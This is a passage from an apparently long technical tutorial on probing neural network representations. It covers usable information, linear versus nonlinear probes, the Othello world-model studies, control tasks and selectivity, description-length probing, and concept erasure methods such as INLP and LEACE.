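Mutual information never rises along a row, but linearly usable information can. The AND label shows that accuracy can be a poor substitute for either measure. A probe on the network's output predicts AND correctly for three of the four inputs, which is no better than always answering 0. But the probe has learned that an output of 1 rules out AND, which provides 0.31 bits of information about the label.

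Xu and colleagues give encryption as a more realistic example. With a public-key cipher such as RSA, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the message from the encrypted text, so the encrypted and decrypted texts contain the same information about what the message means. A language model can use only the decrypted text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, and they argue that learning good features does the same.

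The label's entropy minus the probe's test loss is a lower bound on mutual information, possibly a very loose one, and also a direct estimate of how much information about the label a linear classifier can use. The second interpretation fits the questions that people usually ask with linear probes. If the predictors' log-probabilities are bounded, the error of this estimate is guaranteed to shrink, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and it is larger for families of predictors that can fit random labels more easily. Mutual information, by contrast, is very hard to estimate in high dimensions.

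The drawback is that usable information depends on V, the set of predictors allowed. If V includes networks with two hidden ReLU units, the raw bits have 1 bit of usable information about XOR, the same as the hidden layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the general point that two representations may have different amounts of usable information for a limited predictor but the same amount for a more powerful one.

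Processing can help a predictor that is uncertain about the data's distribution, as well as one with limited computing power. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) considers the uncertain predictor. Suppose a label depends on how far a count is above or below its average, and the predictor doesn't know the average. Subtracting the true average from every count helps this predictor, although it adds no information about the label in the ordinary sense. A probe with little training data is similarly uncertain about the distribution.

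### Linear or nonlinear probes

A linear probe can miss much of the information in a representation. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) is a self-supervised method that trains a network to pick out the true continuation of a signal from a set of alternatives. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) trained such a network on 100 hours of speech from 251 speakers, then fitted classifiers to its 256-number activations to predict which of 41 phones (speech sounds) was being spoken.

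| Features and classifier | Phone accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained network, linear probe | 27.6 |
| MFCC (hand-designed audio features), linear probe | 39.7 |
| CPC, linear probe | 64.6 |
| CPC, probe with one hidden layer | 72.5 |
| Same architecture trained on the labels | 74.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced the gap to the supervised network from 10 points to about 2, so some of the information about phones was present but not linearly accessible. Van den Oord and colleagues don't report a hidden-layer probe on the untrained network, so it isn't clear how much of the extra 7.9 points depends on what CPC learned and how much a stronger classifier could get from any features.

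*Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (2026) uses frozen representations of chemical compounds to predict whether a compound is active in biological tests. It measures success by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On one dataset, a nonlinear probe raised the score of a representation called CLOOME from 0.549 to 0.607. The same kind of network trained from scratch on CLOOME's input, a chemical fingerprint of each compound, scored 0.606, so the representation gave the nonlinear probe no meaningful advantage over the input on this task.

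*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) subtracts from a model's activations everything that a linear function of a molecule's chemical composition can predict, then trains probes to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Linear regression fails, with an R² of about −0.003, but gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, reach 0.68 to 0.95. The paper calls this inflation, but the information is still present, because the subtraction removes only its linear part. The trees' scores are misleading only if they are read as a measure of what is linearly accessible.

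There are also many kinds of nonlinear probe to choose from. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a probe flexible enough to approximate any function can produce a positive result through its flexibility alone. Because two networks can do the same computation with different internal coordinates, the paper proposes that a family of probes should be stable under such changes of coordinates. Linear probes are stable under any invertible linear change A, because the weights WA⁻¹ on the new activations give the same scores as W on the old ones. This equivalence is no longer exact if training penalizes large weights.

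The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe may matter little when only comparing models or layers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probes language models for directions and angles. In preliminary experiments, nonlinear probes raised accuracy for both LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Qwen still scored higher, and its accuracy still rose through layer 20 and then fell. In the compound study, the representation that scored highest with the linear probe also scored highest with the nonlinear one.

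A reasonable approach is to fit both a linear and a nonlinear probe to the trained network's representations, and to fit nonlinear probes to the raw input and an untrained network's representations. The linear score estimates what information is linearly accessible, and the nonlinear score better estimates what is present. Only the comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network show whether training made a difference.

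### Simple probes can favour trivial representations

In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues tested the effect of requiring probes to be simple. They compared BERT with fastText and with two representations that contain only a word's identity. One gives each word a fixed random vector. The other is one-hot, which gives each word its own position in a list of zeros, and in their setup they learned a vector for each word along with the probe. For each combination of language, representation and task, they fitted 100 linear probes, half with varying penalties on the nuclear norm and half with a limit on the rank. They tested five languages on two tasks, labelling parts of speech and the grammatical relation between a pair of words.

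One study judged representations by how well very simple probes could use them to label parts of speech and the relations between words. One-hot and random vectors almost always beat BERT, a result the study calls nonsensical. It plausibly attributes this to word identity, which is the most useful clue in both tasks and is trivially easy to read from one-hot vectors. Looking up words in a dictionary built from the training data gets 86% of English parts of speech and 68% of relation labels right.

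Some of the one-hot advantage may also come from the setup, which penalizes only the probe's weight matrix. The one-hot vectors train along with the probe, so they can grow while the weights stay small. This growth can't explain why fixed random vectors did well, although the penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the activations.

"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" proposes reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes for a representation form a curve. The curve is summarised by its hypervolume, the area under it over a fixed range of complexity. Easy tasks remain a problem even with this method. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity measured by the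 nuclear norm.

They therefore tried a harder task, dependency parsing, which requires finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They measured a probe's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled labels. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText, 0.39 for random vectors and 0.32 for one-hot. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi (0.27 to 0.25). If a task can be nearly solved from word identity alone, a score on it is weak evidence about context, whichever probe is used.

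### A board that looked nonlinear

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, with eight layers and 512-number activations, on 20 million sequences of legal moves. The training data did not include the rules or a description of the board, yet the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. They then probed each layer for whether each tile was black, white or empty.

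Linear probes did badly, with error never below 20%, compared with about 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.7% at the network's best layer. On the untrained network their error was still around 26%, so they couldn't work out the board without the trained network's representations. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation seemed to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

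They also tested whether the model used the information. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe reported a different state for one tile, and then let the model continue. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N highest-scoring moves and counted the wrong and missing ones. The model averaged 0.12 errors on boards that legal play can reach and 0.06 on boards that it can't. Without the change to the activations, it averaged 2.68 and 2.59.

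Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes were about 75% accurate on the black and white labels from the second layer onward. On the new labels they reached 99.6%, higher than the 98.7% that nonlinear probes reached on the black and white labels.

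The XOR problem explains the difference. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. If the model represents "mine" and whose turn it is as separate directions, colour is an XOR-type function of the two, and no single linear probe can compute it for all turns. Such a probe could still recognise empty tiles, which made up about 53% of Li and colleagues' data. If it guessed the colour of the remaining tiles, it would be about 76% accurate, close to what Nanda and colleagues found. Fitting separate probes to odd and even moves would also have solved the problem, because "mine" always means the same colour within each set.

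Nanda and colleagues' probe on an untrained network was only 34% to 37% accurate, worse than the 61.8% from always guessing a tile's most common state at that point in the game. The untrained network is therefore a weak baseline for judging how much of the 99.6% came from training. Their interventions are better evidence. They added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer, without gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way led to 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without intervention, and erasing a disc led to 0.02, compared with 2.73.

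Both interventions worked, so the success of the first didn't show that the representation was nonlinear. Li and colleagues had found the right information, but their labels made it look more complicated than it was. A second study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also got between 90.8% and 99.5% accuracy across the eight layers with the labels "mine" and "yours". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

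Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the model. Their example is a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents distance squared, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on which label the researcher considers natural.

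### What a low score shows

A linear probe's accuracy can be low because the representation lacks the information, because it encodes the information nonlinearly, because the label is badly chosen, or because the probe had too little data.

Lack of data is the easiest explanation to check. If accuracy drops noticeably when the probe is refit on half of the training examples, adding examples to the full set would probably raise it. The number needed can be large: the Turkish part-of-speech probes of Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had almost 38,000 training words and still produced a negative gain, though the true gain cannot be negative. Accuracy can also vary by chance, and Zhou and Srikumar found that it could differ by about 8% between training runs of the same classifier.

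If adding a hidden layer to the probe raises its score on the trained network but not on an untrained one, as it did for Othello, the trained network contains the information in a form that a linear probe can't read with those labels. The network may encode the information nonlinearly, or the labels may be badly chosen, and this result doesn't show which. There is no general procedure for finding better labels, but one useful test is to split the examples by another variable, such as whose turn it is, and fit a linear probe to each part. If the separate probes succeed where the joint one failed, the label probably combines two things that the network represents separately.

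The hardest claim to establish is that information is absent from a representation. We know that the XOR network's output has lost part of the AND label only because we can list all four inputs. In a large network, the best available evidence is that several flexible probes, trained on plenty of data, fail on the activations but succeed on the raw input. Even then, the network may have kept the information in a form too hard for any of those probes to decode, as encryption does.

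## Baselines and control tasks

A probe's accuracy means little until we know what other methods would score on the same data. Belinkov illustrates this with a made-up probe that scores 87.8, asking whether that is high and what to compare it with. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports almost the same score, 87.81% accuracy, for a real linear probe fitted to the last layer of GPT-2. The probe sorted phrases into 18 types of named entity, such as dates and organisations.

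### What 87.8% has to beat

The simplest baseline is to give every example the most common label. On the entity task this scores 15.9%, and guessing evenly among the 18 types scores 5.6%, so an accuracy of 87.8% looks impressive. It would look less impressive on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, because always giving the more common answer there is right 78.3% of the time.

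A harder comparison is a probe on simpler features of the same input, such as word vectors that ignore context. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, made this comparison for ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo has two recurrent layers, which read a sentence word by word and carry a running state along, on top of context-free word vectors. Voita and Titov also probed a version in which they had replaced all the weights above the word vectors with random ones. Here is the accuracy of their probes, in percent:

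| Features | Part of speech | Grammatical relations | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 91.3 | 80.9 | 92.3 |
| First layer, random weights | 95.7 | 90.3 | 93.5 |
| First layer, trained weights | 97.8 | 94.0 | 95.0 |

On what appears to be the same entity data, a probe on the context-free word vectors scored more than four points higher than the linear probe on GPT-2. Voita and Titov used a probe with two hidden layers, but that explains little of the gap, because a similar probe on GPT-2 scored only 88.4%. On grammatical relations, a score of 87.8% would be higher than the word vectors' score but lower than the random network's. Random recurrent layers mix information about neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe can learn to use it. The untrained layers in Alain and Bengio's digit classifier helped the probes in a similar way.

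Random networks aren't always strong baselines. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all of GPT-2's weights, the linear probe's accuracy on entities fell to 29.8%, far below the 93.5% in the table. The architectures and probes differ, but a large part of the gap probably comes from the word vectors, which Voita and Titov kept in their trained form. The term "random baseline" can therefore mean very different things in different papers.

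Researchers also compare probes with an upper bound. Belinkov lists estimates of human performance, the best published result, and a model trained end to end, meaning that all of its weights are trained on the labels, starting from the raw input. Van den Oord and colleagues used an end-to-end model in their speech experiment, and their linear probe closed 79% of the gap between the untrained network and that model. Such a model is only loosely an upper bound, because when labels are scarce, training from scratch can do worse than a probe on a network trained on far more unlabelled data.

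### A random tag for every word

These baselines don't show how much of the task the probe has learned by itself. A part-of-speech probe could identify each word from its activations and memorise which tag usually goes with it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure a probe's capacity to do this by keeping the activations the same and changing the labels.

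Their method distinguishes a word type, which is an entry in the vocabulary, from a word token, which is one occurrence of it in a text. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, it works like this:

1. For each word type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, in roughly the proportions in which the tags occur in real text.
2. Label every token with the tag of its type, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe again, with the same settings and activations, on the random tags.
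4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

In "they run before the morning run", the first "run" is a verb and the second is a noun. In the control task, both get the same random tag, which might be adverb. The tag of "run" doesn't help predict the tag of "walk", so the probe has to memorise each word's tag separately and can only guess on words missing from the training data.

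Hewitt and Liang used about 40,000 English sentences to train probes on the first recurrent layer of ELMo. The multilayer probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The probes are practically tied on the real tags, but the multilayer probes do about 22 points better than the linear one on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the multilayer probes' 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may come from their greater capacity and reveal nothing about ELMo. The linear probe also memorises 71.2% of the random tags with only about 46,000 weights (1,024 activations times 45 tags). It probably helps that accuracy is measured over tokens, since a few common words make up much of any text.

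Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried six ways to limit their probes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not reliably help, and early stopping had little effect on part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. It raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. This small probe has about 10,700 weights, less than a quarter of the number in the full linear probe, yet it gets more random tags right (80.6% against 71.2%). The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech, because the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one.

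Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Multilayer probes were still the most accurate on the real task even after tuning for selectivity, which suggests that the representations contain some syntactic information that a bilinear probe can't extract. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer a multilayer probe in this case.

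### Comparing layers by selectivity

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer is slightly better than its second for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. These are the results for linear probes:

| Features | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
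| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network, but its selectivity is about 11 points higher because the random tags are harder to predict from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and on the untrained network use word identity as a clue, and that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. If so, a probe on the second layer would have to use something closer to part of speech itself to reach nearly the same accuracy.

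This hypothesis is reasonable, but the claim that these probes are "unable to rely on word identity" is too strong. A linear probe that gets 65% of arbitrary word-by-word tags right can clearly identify many words. The table also shows that selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, since only the activations change across the three rows.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues, who argue for using the most accurate probe available, agree that probing needs controls but object to this control task. They argue that it doesn't resemble language because it always gives a word the same random tag, whereas a real English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. They also point out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the task almost perfectly by returning the tag stored for each word in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If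 3% of test tokens are new words and the most common tag covers 13% of those, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%.

They also ask why probes should be chosen by selectivity, which favours probes that are bad at memorising, when people learn a language partly by memorising words.

The complaint about ambiguity seems weak to me as a criticism of the measurement, since a test of memory doesn't need to resemble language.

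The objection to penalising memorisation is stronger when researchers use selectivity to choose a probe, because knowing a language includes remembering a word's usual part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang found that a multilayer probe often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural, and that a linear probe did so much less often. They suspect that the multilayer probe combined two clues, "ends like a plural" and "proper noun", in a way the linear probe could not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a more accurate probe misreads the representation less often overall. The more accurate probe was ahead by only 0.1 points here, so their reply does little to resolve the disagreement.

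Their alternative is a control function, which changes the activations and keeps the real labels. If R is the representation, T the label and c the control function, the gain is

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R).

Pimentel and colleagues compare BERT with fastText using a control function that replaces each contextual vector with a vector for the word type alone. For English parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain over this control is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the label's entropy. With one-hot vectors as the control, the gain is 0.41 bits. A control function of this kind is another comparison with simpler input features, measured in bits. Pimentel and colleagues admit that with perfect probes the gain would equal I(T;S|W), the information about the label T that the sentence S adds to the word W, which is a property of English rather than of BERT.

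### Are the two controls equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's worry and then argue that the two controls amount to nearly the same thing. They start by rearranging the formula that Pimentel and colleagues used for a probe's expected loss:

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

H(T) is fixed, so a low loss can come from a representation rich in information or from a probe that fits the task well, giving it a small KL divergence. Pimentel and colleagues had called this distinction a false dichotomy, but the two causes are distinct in the formula.

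Zhu and Rudzicz then measure selectivity as a difference in loss instead of accuracy. Let C be the control label and KL_C the probe's divergence on the control task. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

H(C) − H(T) + I(T;R) − I(C;R) + KL_C − KL.

If the control labels are independent of the representation, I(C;R) is zero, which leaves three terms: I(T;R), a constant, and the difference between two divergences. The error in the estimated gain of a control function is also the difference between two divergences, so Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the criteria are equivalent apart from constant terms.

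The assumption of independence doesn't fit Hewitt and Liang's control task. In that task, the label is a fixed function of the word type, and the activations largely reveal the word type, which is why a linear probe predicts 71.2% of the random tags. If every vector identifies its word, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, then I(C;R) equals H(C), and a perfect probe would have no loss on the control task. The derivation would apply if the tags were drawn separately for each token.

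Their experiments don't show much agreement either. They trained probes on BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings in English, French and Spanish, and compared how the two criteria rank them. The rank correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. They call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of each criterion, but those correlations are also low, at 0.06 to 0.18.

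### A probe that does well on random tags

Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran into the dependence on the representation from another direction. They wanted a probe that learns as little as possible by itself, so they used no separate classifier. Instead, they put 200 learned vectors in front of the input to a frozen GPT-2, and GPT-2 then predicted the part of speech as its next token. This is their prompting probe. The table gives accuracy in percent on trained GPT-2 and on GPT-2 with random weights:

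| Probe | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the best probe by the random-weight baseline because it learns almost nothing from an untrained network, where always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58%. But it is the worst by selectivity on the trained network, with 19.80 points compared with 24.43 for the multilayer probe and 40.81 for the linear probe.

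They resolved the contradiction by running the control task on the untrained network too. The prompting probe's accuracy on random tags was 74.48% with the trained network but 7.66% with the untrained one, and the other probes also lost accuracy. If the control task measured only what a probe can memorise, accuracy would not depend on the network. But a probe has to identify a word before it can remember the word's random tag, and training had made the words easier to identify. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on one fixed representation, though even there it can disagree with the random-weight baseline, as it did here.

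The results for the untrained network are a clearer sign of memorisation. The multilayer probe scores 47.89% on real tags and 45.71% on random ones, so almost all of its accuracy there could come from recognising words and remembering their tags.

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it's less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. For sentence properties, he describes control datasets, which hold the property constant in the data used to train the network itself.

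### Counting bits instead of errors

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that separated the real task from the random one. Voita and Titov try to avoid this search by measuring the effort needed to reach a given accuracy as well as the accuracy itself. Their measure is description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

If the sender and the receiver share a probe, an ideal code uses −log2(p) bits for a label to which the probe gives probability p. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. The total over all labels is the probe's cross-entropy in bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, and sending its weights needs bits too.

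The online code gets around this by training the probe on both sides. The sender and receiver agree on the type of probe, its random starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. With K classes and blocks that end at examples t1, t2, …, tS, where tS = n is the size of the dataset, the code length is

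L = t1 · log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(y from t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | x from t_i + 1 to t_(i+1)),

with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1. Here x stands for the activations, y for the labels, and p_i for the probe trained on the first t_i examples. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks that end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, roughly doubling each time. This takes ten fits, but together they use only about as many examples as one fit on the full dataset.

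Suppose there are 800 examples in two equally common classes, and probes A and B both reach 95% accuracy on new data, with a loss of 0.3 bits per label, once they have trained on all 800. Probe A learns quickly and probe B slowly:

| Labels sent | Training examples so far | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
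| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.5 | 200 |
| All | | | 350 | | 550 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. If the receiver already had the trained probe, it would take 240 bits for either A or B. Voita and Titov interpret the bits beyond those 240 as the code length of the model, which is 110 bits for A and 310 for B. The total code lengths, 350 bits for A and 550 for B, therefore distinguish two probes that accuracy can't.

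A probe with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on ELMo's word vectors, reached 93.7% accuracy on real parts of speech and 93.1% on random tags, but the online code took 166 kilobits to send the real tags and 416 to send the random ones. Both are far below the roughly 5,200 kilobits needed to send all 950,028 training labels without a probe.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels. Training minimises the total, and weights that need less precision take fewer bits. Training also removes units that save fewer bits on the labels than their weights take up. On the word vectors, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to find small probes for the real task by hand. The two codes gave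 similar rankings, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the coding scheme.

The main claim for description length is that it is more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tested ten probe settings. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real tags in eight settings, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The random seed also changed which layer had the higher accuracy. The first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. The code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart across five seeds, and in the default setting they were 96 and 115 kilobits.

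The online code on the word vectors was stable for the real tags, varying only from 163 to 173 kilobits across the ten settings, but for the random tags it varied from 275 to 438. When Voita and Titov say that accuracy is wrong in those eight settings, they assume that the real task should score higher. A word vector without context fully determines the random tag but not always the real one, because a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb. Higher accuracy on the random tags therefore correctly measures how well each label can be predicted, while code length also reflects how quickly a probe can learn to predict it.

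Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, and description length is one answer. It depends on the type of probe, and it grows with the number of examples, so comparisons only make sense on the same dataset.

### Separating content from position

The idea behind control tasks can be adapted to shortcuts other than memorising words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* for language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They took the activation vector at each token of the chain and inserted it into a second run, in which the same model answered the same question immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. They repeated this for 25 tasks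 with LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and fitted linear probes to predict the label from the vector alone.

On average, 17% of LLaMA's vectors and 28% of Qwen's were recovering, so a probe that always answered "failed" would have high accuracy. The evaluation used AUROC instead of accuracy and kept all vectors from each question in the same fold. Mean AUROC over the 25 tasks was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen.

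There is an obvious shortcut. Vectors from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could estimate a vector's position and predict the success rate there, without reading anything about whether that particular vector helps. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for it. The origin control gives every position in the chain one fixed random label, much as Hewitt and Liang give every word type a fixed random tag. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the label no longer depends on the individual vector. For both, selectivity is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's:

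| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position control tests for the shortcut more directly. A probe that can learn only the success rate of each position scores 0.552 and 0.532, barely above chance (0.5), so position explains little of the real probes' scores. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 probes, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgement task, where the real probe scored 0.524, close to chance.

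The within-position control doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Some questions may be easier to recover than others, and the shuffle also breaks the link between labels and questions, so a probe that recognises features of easy questions would still beat the control. So would a probe that recognises the token being written, such as a number that happens to be the answer. Ruling out these shortcuts would require further controls, such as shuffling the labels within each question.

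## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

Researchers train a probe separately, after the network is trained, and its loss doesn't depend on the network's predictions. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing. Probing uses the network only to produce activations, so it can show that a property correlates with them but not that the property affects the network's output.

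A probe can find a property that the network doesn't use, as adding a third hidden unit to the XOR network shows. The new unit copies the first input bit, h3 = relu(x1), and has zero weight in the output, which stays h1 − 2·h2. A probe can now predict the first bit perfectly from the hidden layer, which it couldn't do when (0, 1) and (1, 0) had the same activations. But changing h3 doesn't affect the output. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change either the data the network trains on or its activations.

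### Training on data where a property cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) changed the training data. Their networks took a premise and a hypothesis and predicted whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The data came from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. The researchers studied three properties: the tense of the main verb, the number (singular or plural) of the subject, and the number of the direct object.

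They built a control dataset for each property. For tense, they kept the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on as many pairs from the full data. They then froze the networks and fitted probes on other sentences, half with each value of the property, so always guessing one value scored 50%. The probes had one hidden layer of 200 units, so they weren't linear. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence.

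| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

They tested four kinds of network on the three properties, and the largest gap between the two columns was 2.6 points. In two of the twelve comparisons, the network trained with the property held constant scored slightly higher. Memorised words can't explain the results, because the probes' training and test sentences used different words for the property.

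Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the averaging network trained on all of MultiNLI started with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and whether tense had varied in training again made little difference.

The control datasets probably still contained some sentences with the other value. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with a parser, and its labels matched the probing benchmark's labels only 88% to 89% of the time.

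Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. The premise and hypothesis were strings of the letters a and b, and the right answer depended only on whether the two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. A probe detected the c with accuracy well above chance, though the letter was irrelevant to the task. When they shrank the network from 600 units to 10, accuracy on the task barely changed but the probe's accuracy fell. Networks with spare capacity may keep information that the task doesn't require.

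### Removing a direction and watching the output

These experiments require training a network from scratch. For a network that already exists, researchers can instead remove a property from the activations:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property to a layer, which gives a weight vector w.
2. Subtract from each activation vector h its component along w, h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²)·w. Now h′·w = 0, so the probe gives every input the same score.
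3. Pass h′ through the rest of the network and compare the output with the original output.

One pass is often not enough, because a new probe may find the property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats steps 1 and 2 until a new linear classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label. With many classes, each round removes one direction per class.

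*LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a formula. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The "if" direction follows from convexity, because the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. For a linear classifier, that average score is the score of the class's mean activation. If all classes share one mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than giving every input the same score.

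The raw XOR bits already meet this condition, since the inputs with label 1 and those with label 0 both have the mean (0.5, 0.5). The XOR network still computes the label from these bits, so later non-linear layers can recover a property from a layer that meets the *LEACE* condition.

To equalise the means, LEACE first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then projects out the directions that correlate with the label and undoes the rescaling. Of all linear maps (with a constant added) that equalise the means, this one changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. With two classes, let δ be the difference between the class means, m the overall mean and u = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The result is

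r(h) = h − δ · (u·(h − m)) / (u·δ).

Linear discriminant analysis classifies along the direction u. LEACE measures the property along u but subtracts it along δ.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed six properties, one at a time, from the output of BERT's last block and measured how often the final layer still predicted the right word. The intact model was right 94% of the time because the words were visible in the input.

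Any damage to the activations may hurt predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions. If that hurts predictions as much as removing the property does, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

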